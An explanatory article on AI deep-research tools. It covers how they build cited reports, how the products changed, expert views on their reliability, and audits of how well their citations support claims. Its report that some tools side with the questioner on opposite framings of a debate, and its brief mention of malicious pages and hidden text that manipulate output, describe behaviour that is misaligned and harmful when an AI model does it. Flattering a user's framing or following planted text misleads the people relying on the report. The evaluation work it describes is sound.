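# How reliable AI deep-research tools are, and how to measure the noise in their reports

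## How deep-research tools turn web pages into a report

A deep-research tool is an AI system that plans searches, reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations to answer a user's question. Google released a product called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have their own. People use these tools for market analysis, literature reviews and background checks on companies, and to choose a camera or a car. A report usually arrives within half an hour, can run to thousands of words and looks like an analyst wrote it. How far a reader can rely on the report, and how much of it is worth reading, depends a good deal on how the tool produced it.

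A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. In a chatbot with web search, a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more) runs a search, reads the results and writes a short answer with links. A deep-research tool searches repeatedly, using what it finds in each round to decide what to look for next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems for research, describes this loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize, and finds that products are increasingly converging on it. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, contrasts an ordinary model, which goes straight from prompt to output, with an agent (a model that uses tools such as a search engine in a loop), which plans, searches, reads and repeats before it writes the report.

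The line between ordinary web search and deep research is not always clear. In October 2026, the podcast host Mikah Sargent asked several tools the same question about heat pumps for TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). ChatGPT's ordinary web search took two and a half minutes and used 12 sources, while its deep-research mode took four minutes and used seven.

### One question, step by step

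Suppose a transport officer in a town with cold winters asks whether the town should replace its 40 diesel buses with battery-electric ones.

The tool first makes a plan that splits the question into smaller ones: what the buses cost, how far they run in frost, where they would charge, how other towns have fared. ChatGPT and Gemini can both show users the plan and let them change it before the research begins. An omission at this point is hard to repair. If the plan leaves out the cost of new batteries some years on, the tool may never search for it, and the finished report won't show that it is missing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system in which several planning agents each search briefly before proposing an outline. Another agent merges the outlines, and a critic looks for missing questions and cases. In Meituan's tests,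 combining several outlines helped, but refining the plan further had mixed effects.

The tool then searches the web. Google's agent runs about 80 searches for a typical task, and a more thorough version, Deep Research Max, may run 160. In Anthropic's tool, Claude Research, a lead agent starts three to five subagents, which search at the same time, each on its own part of the question, according to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. The likely fault at this stage is a poor choice of sources. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions consistently picked content farms, sites that churn out pages to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. The company says that adding advice on source quality to the prompts (the written instructions to the model) helped.

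The order of the searches also matters because, as the LongCat team points out, early finds can steer later ones. If the first good page on electric buses comes from a manufacturer, the tool may go on collecting that manufacturer's success stories. Some questions also have no public answer. The prompt in *DAGent* (2026), which describes another research system, tells the model to assume that a discoverable answer exists and to exhaust all reasonable avenues. This keeps the model from giving up early, but it doesn't suit a question such as the resale value of a bus model that no town has yet resold. Google instead recommends that users tell the agent to state that a figure is unavailable rather than estimate it.

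The pages the tool opens go into the model's context window, the text it can work with at one time. Google estimates that a typical task uses 250,000 tokens of input, with a token being roughly three quarters of an English word. Half or more of that input is text the agent passes in repeatedly as it works. Deep Research Max can take in 900,000 tokens. The tool can misread the pages, for example by mistaking a forecast for a measurement or attributing one bus model's range to another. It can also encounter text written to mislead it. Google warns of malicious web pages and of hidden text in uploaded files that manipulates the output.

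Many systems condense the material as they go because there is so much of it. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents write short snippets with source labels, an aggregator combines the snippets for each task into a mini-report, and a writer composes the final text from the mini-reports. The writer is therefore two steps removed from the web pages. *DAGent* has the model keep a running "Fact Sheet" of figures, dates and their sources. Condensing loses detail. Suppose a page reports that the buses lost 40% of their range on the coldest morning of the year. The snippet might shorten this to "40% range loss in winter", and the report might then apply the 40% to every day from November to March. Condensing can also drop evidence before its relevance is clear, as the LongCat team warns.

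LongCat has each research agent write its own section directly from what it has read. The sections overlap because the agents work at the same time without seeing each other's sections. An editing agent then reads the whole draft, decides which section keeps the repeated material, and notes any conflicts. Other agents then revise the draft section by section. The team acknowledges that editing can also lose useful details, and cites earlier work in which revising a report damaged its coverage or citations.

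A writing model can also add claims that no source contains. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), warned that the tool could make up facts, draw wrong inferences and struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and that it often failed to convey its uncertainty.

Deep-research tools add citations at the end or, in some systems, attach a source label to each fact in the notes and keep it there through to the final text. Claude Research has a separate subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. With either method, a link may end up beside the wrong claim. For example, an editing agent might merge a sentence about range with one about price and keep only one link, or the link might lead to a page on electric buses that does not contain the figure. A reader can catch this fault by opening the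 page. The hole in the plan and the lost "coldest morning" are much harder to see from outside the tool, and a test that mainly checks links will miss the hole in the plan entirely.

### The products since December 2024

Google's first version ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The launch post, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, already describes the usual routine, in which the tool drafts a plan for the user to approve, searches repeatedly over a few minutes, and writes a report with links. OpenAI's tool came out on 2 February 2025, using a version of the o3 model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success) on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. A cheaper version on o4-mini followed in April. By June 2025 Anthropic had described how Claude Research worked, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents.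 Multi-agent systems like this used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

Since then, the tools have mostly kept their names, but their underlying models have changed. Google moved from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and then to Gemini 3, according to its page *Gemini Deep Research*. In December 2025 it released an agent for developers built on Gemini 3 Pro, announced in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduced two successors built on Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026. Google's documentation still listed those two in November 2026, when Gemini 4 was already available for follow-up questions. OpenAI moved its tool to a model based on GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and let users restrict it to sites they trust. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, refers only to "the latest models". In late November, OpenAI began adding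 a version of GPT-6.2 Sol with better web research to ChatGPT's ordinary Chat tab, rather than to the deep-research tool, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*.

All this means that test results go out of date quickly. *DRACO* (2026) is Perplexity's benchmark of 100 research tasks, on which its own tool came first. It was published in February 2026 but tested an o3 version of OpenAI's tool from June 2025, which is different from the version ChatGPT users get today.

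OpenAI gave 5 to 30 minutes as the running time at launch. Google says that most tasks should finish within 20 minutes and sets a limit of 60. Measured times look like this:

| Tool | Average time over 100 tasks, *DRACO*, early 2026 | Time on one question, TWiT.tv, October 2026 | Sources in that one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI / ChatGPT | 30 minutes (o3) | 4 minutes | 7 |
| Gemini | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 |
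| Perplexity | 4 minutes (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 6 minutes | 17 |
| Claude | research mode not tested | 5 minutes | 50 |

The October column comes from a single question, and TWiT.tv labels its write-up AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the figures show little more than an order of magnitude. The source counts still help correct the impression the advertising gives. OpenAI advertises "hundreds of online sources" and Google up to hundreds of websites, but those are pages the tool may go through, and far fewer may appear in the report.

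Report length varies as much. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, an early tester received a 4,955-word report after five minutes. In *DRACO*, average output ranged from about 8,800 tokens for Perplexity's tool with Opus 4.6 to about 24,900 for OpenAI's with o3, and the longer outputs did not score higher. Those averages equal about 6,600 to 18,700 words if all the output is report text, but token counts can include intermediate work that the user never sees.

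### Words for judging a report

Suppose the officer's report contains this sentence about an invented town: "Kaldvik bought twelve electric buses in 2023 and cut its fuel bill by a fifth." A *claim* is the smallest statement in a report that a person can check on its own, so this sentence contains two. *Citation support* is whether the cited page states or clearly implies the claim. If the link leads to council minutes showing that the town bought twelve electric buses in 2023, the first claim has support. *Factual accuracy* is whether a claim is true according to the best available evidence, whatever page it cites. If the town's accounts show a saving of a tenth, the claim about the fuel bill is inaccurate even if a newspaper printed it.

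A report can pass on both counts and still leave out half of what the officer needs. To measure how complete a report is, someone must first list the facts and points that a good answer should contain. Each item on the list is a *nugget*, such as "electric buses lose range in frost". *Coverage* is the share of nuggets that the report contains, so a report with 12 of 20 nuggets has 60% coverage.

A *rubric* is broader. It is a list of criteria, written for one question, that someone uses to score a report. One criterion for the buses might be "gives the range at minus ten degrees". For *DRACO*, an expert typically spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with help from a language model, and a second expert then reviewed it. The rubrics average 39 criteria per task, about half of them on factual accuracy. Most criteria add points, but 415 of the 3,934 describe faults and take points away. A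 dangerous medical recommendation can lose a report 500 points, while a correct fact earns at most 20.

Most research teams can't ask people for nearly four thousand verdicts on every tool, so they use an *automated judge*, a language model that scores a report or checks a claim in place of a person. In DRACO, the judge would take the bus report and the criterion about minus ten degrees and return "met" or "unmet" with a short justification. A program would then add up the points.

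*Noise* is text that gives the reader nothing usable because it is irrelevant to the question, repeated, generic, unsupported or false. For example, "Public transport plays an important role in modern cities" is noise to a transport officer. Once researchers have decided what to count, they can express noise as a share of a report's sentences or words.

A claim can have some of these qualities without the others. Take another invented sentence, followed by a link: "Kaldvik's electric buses lost 40% of their range in January." If the link leads to a newspaper article that gives 40%, but the bus company's own records show 25%, the claim is supported but false. If the records do show 40%, but the link leads to a page about ticket prices, the claim is true but unsupported. If the records and the linked page both give 40%, but the figure already appears twice in the report, the claim is true and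 supported but of no use to the officer. Checking the facts would catch the first problem and opening the link would catch the second, but neither would catch the repetition.

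## Three views on how far the reports can be relied on

People who have tried deep-research tools disagree about which of these faults matters most. Some find that the tools already do useful research in minutes, despite their faults. Others won't rely on a report until someone has checked its claims. A third group considers false claims the smaller problem, because in their experience the reports leave out important points or mix them with less important material, and the usual scores don't show this. Many of the best-known opinions date from early 2025, when OpenAI's tool ran on o3, so the reasons people gave are now more useful than their descriptions of the product.

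### The tools already do useful research work

The developers argue mainly that the tools save time. OpenAI said at launch that its tool does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours, and that users could treat the result as a work product. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "experts on demand", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *We're in Deep Research*. But in OpenAI's own launch figures, the tool succeeded on almost 20% of expert tasks with low economic value and about 9% of those with high value, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*.

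Better support came from people outside the company who tried the tool on subjects they knew. The economist Tyler Cowen had it write several ten-page papers and found each one outstanding. In Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research* (2025), he compared their quality to the work of a good PhD-level research assistant after a week or two on the task. He thought the paper on David Ricardo's theory of rent was better than the other online sources, and used it for a class on the history of economic thought. He wrote that the tool did not seem to make errors, but that it showed no signs of originality.

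The journalist Timothy B. Lee ran a broader test for Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*. Nineteen readers, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher, each sent him a difficult question from their own field. Lee returned one report from OpenAI and one from Google without saying which was which. Sixteen readers preferred OpenAI's report, and seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional. Most estimated that a person would need at least ten hours to produce a comparable report.

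One of them, a retired architect, received a 15,000-word building-code checklist for a large educational building. Part of the official code was behind a paywall, so the tool drew on documents from state education departments, a county in Nevada and a city in Washington state. The architect judged the checklist better than an intern's work and thought it would take a person six to eight hours or more to produce.

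These are expert impressions rather than error counts, and a reader can correctly judge how long a report would take to write but still miss a wrong figure in it. Twelve of the 19 also placed OpenAI's report below the professional level. Kyle Kabasares, a data scientist quoted in the UBC Wiki, would have told a human author, "This needs a lot of work".

The case for the tools is that even flawed reports can be better than the help a user would otherwise have, which may be an intern or nobody. The UBC Wiki lists, under librarians' points of view, a comment that the tools bring research from many sources to questions that previously didn't merit the work. If the town with the 40 diesel buses would never have paid an analyst, a report with a few mistakes may still be better than a guess. That depends on whether the mistakes are in the figures the town uses to decide on the purchase.

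### No report is reliable until someone checks it

In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked one number in a smartphone-market report that OpenAI used as a sample on its product page. The report gave Japan's market as 69% iPhone and 31% Android, citing Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year. Statista's figures, which came from the research firm Kantar, were nearly the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey put the split at about 53% Android and 47% iPhone, so the report's number was inaccurate as well as unsupported. Evans would not have used either source, because Statcounter measures web traffic rather than phones and Statista republishes other people's data.

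A reader who finds one wrong number in a table doesn't know which of the others are wrong. Evans argues that the tool saves no time if the reader has to check them all, and that raising its accuracy from 85% to 91% doesn't help, because only a table that is always right would save the reader from checking.

One objection to Evans's all-or-nothing standard is that human analysts make mistakes too, and their clients still use their work. The standard suits a table for a client, but it is too strict for someone who only wants the gist. Evans makes an exception for experts. If a user needs a 20-page report on a topic they know deeply, the tool can cut a couple of days' work to a couple of hours, because the user can fix the mistakes.

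Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC argue in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) that citations can give readers false reassurance. They distinguish between whether a link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the claim. In their tests of 14 models, the leading ones did well on links and topics, but the pages they cited supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds live, relevant pages may therefore trust the report too much.

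Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research Agents*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that doctors should use the tools as assistants and not as "pseudoexperts". They worry about errors that look harmless to a non-specialist, such as a claim about a trial that never took place. They also worry that doctors who rely on ready-made summaries may defer to them when independent judgement is needed, and that trainees may never learn to appraise a study, which would be a problem even if the tools were accurate.

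The same authors checked one report in full, on biological markers that predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. OpenAI's tool had taken less than eight minutes, and the content and citations all matched the original publications. They warn against assuming that other reports will be as good, and suggest a routine for clinicians:

1. Check that the citations come from authoritative medical sources.
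2. Compare the statements most likely to affect treatment with the original papers or guidelines, and make sure several independent sources back them.
3. Check that the report sticks to the question, doesn't contradict itself and isn't overconfident about weak evidence.

Librarians and research consultants give similar advice. In *Lost in the AI Search Maze?*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2026) warns users at Singapore Management University that a long report with many citations can still omit important sources, favour pages that are easy to find, and mix sources of very different authority. Arthur Weiss (2026) argues in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed* that the researcher's job has shifted from finding information to verifying it. He adds that when a tool reports finding no evidence, it may not have searched the right database, language or archive. Asking a second tool is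 a poor check if both draw on the same material.

Journalism researchers and fact-checkers have raised the same concern about chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact says chatbots have a "confidence problem". Neither article tested long research reports, so both are only indirect evidence of how reliable those reports are.

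### The reports are thin, and the usual scores don't show it

In *Hands on with Deep Research*, education consultant Leon Furze asked OpenAI's tool for a report on classroom methods for autistic students. Furze found the references accurate and the recommendations mostly solid. But Furze knew no teacher who would read a 12,000-word report, and thought a list of sources or a summary of the methods would have been more useful. The tool also wrote a 16,000-word literature review on Furze's PhD topic. It found some of the field's most important papers but didn't explain why they mattered, and it described and summarized the research without analyzing it.

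In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a different disappointment. Kucharski asked the tool to collect published measurements of immune responses to a Covid variant after vaccination in a data file. A paper Kucharski's own team had published the year before included hundreds of these measurements and was an obvious place to start, but the resulting table was "somewhat underwhelming". The tool also wrote a long summary that Kucharski hadn't asked for, though it was acceptable as an overview of a few papers. Checking every sentence of that summary would not have revealed the missing data.

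Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, enjoyed the reports at first because they seemed dense and intelligent. But in *A Bear Case*, posted in March 2025, Ruthenis wrote, "My slop-recognition function has adjusted and the effect is gone," and later explained to a reader that the reports used too many words for too few ideas. On subjects Ruthenis knew well, writing a report from scratch would be easier than rewriting the tool's. Ruthenis also predicted in the post that language models were running out of room to improve. That prediction now looks wrong, but the complaint about wordiness doesn't depend on it.

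A test of coverage could miss this fault, because two reports on electric buses can both have 60% coverage even if one is 2,000 words long and the other 8,000. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 101 tasks, longer reports often scored better because they met more criteria. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, ChatGPT's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800.

The benchmark's creators think the link between length and score partly reflects real information. That is reasonable, since a longer report has room for more information, but the score doesn't show how much else the reader had to get through. Longer outputs did not score higher in DRACO, so the link isn't universal. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes an evaluation that scores redundancy separately from quality and factuality. This helps identify repetition but could miss a generic sentence that appears only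 once.

### What the views agree on

Nobody disputes that the tools are fast, and even the critics find some use for them. Ruthenis considers the reports great overviews of a field for readers who don't need them to be complete and won't depend on any single detail. Kucharski would use one to check for anything missed. Wong and colleagues expect the tools to save time mainly at the start of a project, by narrowing down what a person then has to verify. Enthusiasts accept that the reports contain mistakes. Platformer acknowledged the errors of OpenAI's tool in the same sentence that called it "a remarkable step forward".

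The views differ more on who should use the tools. Evans recommends them to experts, who can correct the mistakes. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, recommends them to people who know little about an area and want an overview before they read the papers. Tay thinks an expert would have little reason to use one except as a test. Tay is writing about specialised academic tools such as Undermind, rather than OpenAI's or Google's, and argues that single errors do less harm when the user only wants the gist and will read the originals anyway.

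This is convincing for scattered mistakes, but less so if a report leaves out a whole school of thought, because then the gist is wrong and a newcomer is unlikely to notice. Weiss makes the related point that verification is harder for someone who knows little about the subject, and suggests asking the tool to argue against its own first answer.

### The questions in dispute

The views part on seven questions.

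1. **Do the cited pages support the claims?** Cowen noticed no errors and Furze found the references accurate, whereas Onweller and colleagues found that many claims had no support on the cited page. These findings can both be right if a quick reader checks that a source exists and is on topic, and an auditor checks each claim against it.

2. **Are the claims true, and does the report choose and present its evidence fairly?** A supported claim can still be false, and a report can also be unfair to its sources by exaggerating them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that models overstate how much of a research question earlier papers have answered.

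3. **Can developers fix the errors?** In 2025 OpenAI expected its tool's faults to improve quickly, while Evans didn't know whether the errors would ever go away. Researchers have since started to trace mistakes to the agents that make them. In one case in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the agent coordinating the work paraphrased a note that cited a Berkshire shareholder letter, and dropped the citation. Developers can work on a fault like that without waiting for a better model.

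4. **Do the reports cover what matters and add insight?** Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Furze quotes, found "novel connections" in a report. Cowen saw no originality, and Furze saw no analysis. On coverage, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) found that even the best system tested missed about half of the papers on an expert list.

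5. **How much of a report is noise?** Furze and Ruthenis give impressions, not measurements. A figure would depend on whom the report is for: a page on how electric motors work might be useful to a new town councillor and noise to the transport officer.

6. **Can readers tell?** A middle school teacher in Lee's test praised a 12,000-word report, the very length that Furze thought no teacher would get through. Ruthenis's change of mind suggests that the writing style can make a report seem more informative than it is, at least until the reader gets used to it. Wong and colleagues doubt that non-experts can spot the subtler errors.

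7. **What does checking cost?** Evans thinks checking a whole table uses up all the time saved, while Wong and colleagues would check only the statements that matter most. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, Tay's collection of research on AI search, lists human verification among the costs that can offset the time saved. The hours that Lee's readers estimated were for producing a comparable report, so they don't settle how much time a careful user would save after checking it.

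## Whether the cited pages support the claims

The direct way to test a report's citations is to open every cited page and compare it with the claim beside the link. Several teams have done this for deep-research tools or similar systems, usually using an automated judge for most of the checking. The support rates they found range from under 40% to over 90%. Some tools cite better than others, but much of the variation comes from how each team counted.

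### How a citation audit works

An auditor goes through a report in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citations. This is easy when the link comes straight after the claim. When a single link stands at the end of a paragraph, the auditor needs a rule about how many of the earlier sentences it covers.
3. Fetch the cited pages. Some have disappeared, and others sit behind a paywall or block automated visitors.
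4. Compare each claim with its page and decide whether the page supports it. Some auditors allow only yes or no. Others add a middle grade, as in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, where the judge gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that are supported by their citations taken together. In the version of precision used for *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes literature surveys, a citation counts if it supports the claim alone or supplies a necessary part of the support.

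Suppose the transport officer's report makes ten claims and has ten links. Four claims have one link each, and each link supports its claim. A fifth claim has two links that both support it. A sixth also has two links, but only one supports it, and the other leads to a page about ticket prices. Two more claims have one link each, and neither page contains the claim. The last two claims have no link. Seven of the ten links support their claims, so precision is 70%. Six of the ten claims have support, so recall is 60%. An auditor who leaves out the two claims without links would report that six out of eight claims have support, or 75%. None of these percentages measures whether the claims are true.

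Early audits tested AI search engines that write short answers. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026). In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. That March, Columbia Journalism Review reported that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The testers ran each query once and asked the tools to identify articles rather than support claims, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of long reports.

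### Links to pages that never existed

An auditor can first check whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports such a check on the links that ten models and tools produced for DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research questions. A program requested each link and, when no page came back, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and had since gone offline. If there was no copy, the researchers classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that the model had probably made up the address.

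Google's deep-research tool, then running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of hallucinated links, at 13.3%. OpenAI's tool had a rate of 3.5%, and the eight models with ordinary web search had a combined rate of 4.8%. Google's reports averaged 113 links and OpenAI's 41, so a typical Google report had about 15 hallucinated links and a typical OpenAI report had one or two.

The archive test counts a real page as invented if the page vanished before the Wayback Machine archived it. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but this error raises them.

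The rate of faulty references also varies with the subject and the length of the list. In a second set of questions, written by experts, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. In the cardiology test in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the testers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 produced ten untraceable references, 17% of its total, all after the eleventh place.

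Developers can largely eliminate dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking program and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block bots, but a check with a real browser suggested that most of those pages exist.

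### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. They built their own research agent and ran 14 models in it, with a prompt that set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The 130 questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search problems. A program matched each link to its sentence and checked whether the link opened. An automated judge then assessed whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

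| Model | Questions answered with citations | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
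| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Some newer models cited worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 came 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 came 11 points below GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Mini cited the most and had the lowest support of the leading companies' models. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model handling more passages mixes up which fact came from which page.

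Several choices in the method probably make these scores too low. The program kept only the first 5,000 characters of each fetched page, roughly 800 words. The team describes this limit for the topic check and gives no other length for the support check. If the support check used the same shortened text, a figure on page 30 of a council's annual report would count as missing even if the model had copied it correctly.

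The rule for pairing claims with links also lowers scores, because a link at the end of a passage covers all the earlier sentences in the passage that have no link of their own. If a model writes four sentences about electric buses and cites a page only for the last one, the other three are checked against that page too and can fail. This is harsh but not unreasonable, since many readers would also assume that the link covers the whole passage. The judge also scored a claim 0 when the judge was uncertain, the same score it gave when the page contradicted the claim.

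The results also come from PwC's agent, not from any product on sale. That agent gave every model the same general-purpose setup, while Anthropic and OpenAI built their tools specially for research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% in PwC's agent, but it could score higher or lower in Anthropic's research tool.

Each model may also have answered far fewer questions than the 130 in the description. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for 16.7% of its questions, which matches 5 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. Every other success rate in the results fits 30 questions too.

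### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 tool calls (such as searches and page visits) to 150. As the limit rose, the share of claims supported by their cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The team concludes that too much information harms the writing. That would matter for commercial tools, since Google's agent runs about 80 searches for a typical task.

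The evidence is weaker than it looks because the team doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on. With two tool calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 of 14 claims, and Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be 4 of 5. The totals could be larger, but a model that makes only two tool calls has little to cite. If Opus had five claims, one more failure would have lowered its score to 60%, close to its score after 150 calls.

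The GPT-5.4 result is harder to dismiss. The share of its claims that the cited pages supported fell from 46% at 10 calls to 17% at 150, and those percentages are consistent with samples of about 100 and 120 claims. But GPT-5.4 produced 2,159 link checks in the main test, or about 70 per question if there were 30 questions. At that rate, 120 claims would come from only about two reports, and two bad reports could have caused the whole drop. Support fell much less between 10 and 100 calls, from 46% to 37%.

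Searching more also changes what a model writes. After two calls it may make a few broad claims that any page on the subject would support, whereas after 150 it may cite exact figures from long documents. Those figures are the claims most likely to fail because of a 5,000-character limit. Heavy searching plausibly leads to more citation errors, but this experiment can't show how large the effect is.

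### Audits of the commercial products

*DeepTRACE*, a paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the most detailed audit of the products themselves. They put 303 questions to AI search engines and deep-research tools through the public websites, and report the results as of 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were on matters of public debate and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

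The method uses two grids, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source the answer lists. In the citation grid, a tick means that the statement cites the source. In the support grid, a tick means that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Comparing the grids shows which citations are wrong and where a statement could have cited a listed source that supports it but didn't.

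The paper illustrates its eight measures with an answer of seven statements and five sources:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question lacks points for or against | No |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has a very confident tone | No |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 6 of 7 |
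| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
| Source necessity | Sources needed to support everything the list can support | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting statement–source pairs that the answer actually cites | 4 of 10 |

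Citation accuracy is close to citation precision as defined above. Thoroughness differs from recall, because a statement with one good citation can still lose points if three other listed sources support it but are not cited.

These were the main results:

| Tool, August 2025 | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research (GPT-5) | 79% | 13% | 55% |
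| You.com deep research | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini deep research | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| You.com ARI | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31% | 59% | 70% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize the accuracy of deep-research tools as 40 to 80%. They report 40.3% for Gemini in their text but 50.3% in their results table.

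The middle column is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, a typical answer had three or four accurate ones. But the other percentages imply about seven relevant statements per answer, only one in forty of which was supported. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. That is unlikely, so the accuracy column deserves more weight.

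That column leaves out the roughly 15% of pages that the team couldn't retrieve, on the grounds that a user probably couldn't open them either. This helps a tool that cites dead links. GPT-5 did most of the judging, and the top-ranked tool, ChatGPT's deep research, also ran on GPT-5. GPT-5's agreement with human annotators on support was only moderate.

The debate questions test whether a tool covers both sides of an issue, which checking links would miss because a one-sided answer can still have accurate citations. Many of the questions are slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" ChatGPT's deep research left out the other side in more than half of the cases, and the team shows it siding with the questioner on opposite framings of the same debate. A transport officer who asks why the town should switch to electric buses may get a well-cited case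 for switching and little about the buses' shorter range in frost.

More recently, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on 40 tasks and scored their evidence from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's tool with GPT-6 scored 86, LongCat scored 84, Kimi scored 77, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini's tool with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. The score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, so it is not the percentage of claims that are supported. The judge opened pages only for claims that might affect its verdict. It agreed with people's preferences on evidence in 59% of comparisons, its lowest rate for any of the five qualities. Most of the team work at Meituan, which makes LongCat.

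Still, OpenAI's tool did better than Google's in all three audits that tested both, which covered invented links, citation accuracy and evidence. The teams used different methods and versions of the tools, so the gap was probably real for the versions they tested. None tested Google's tool with Gemini 4.

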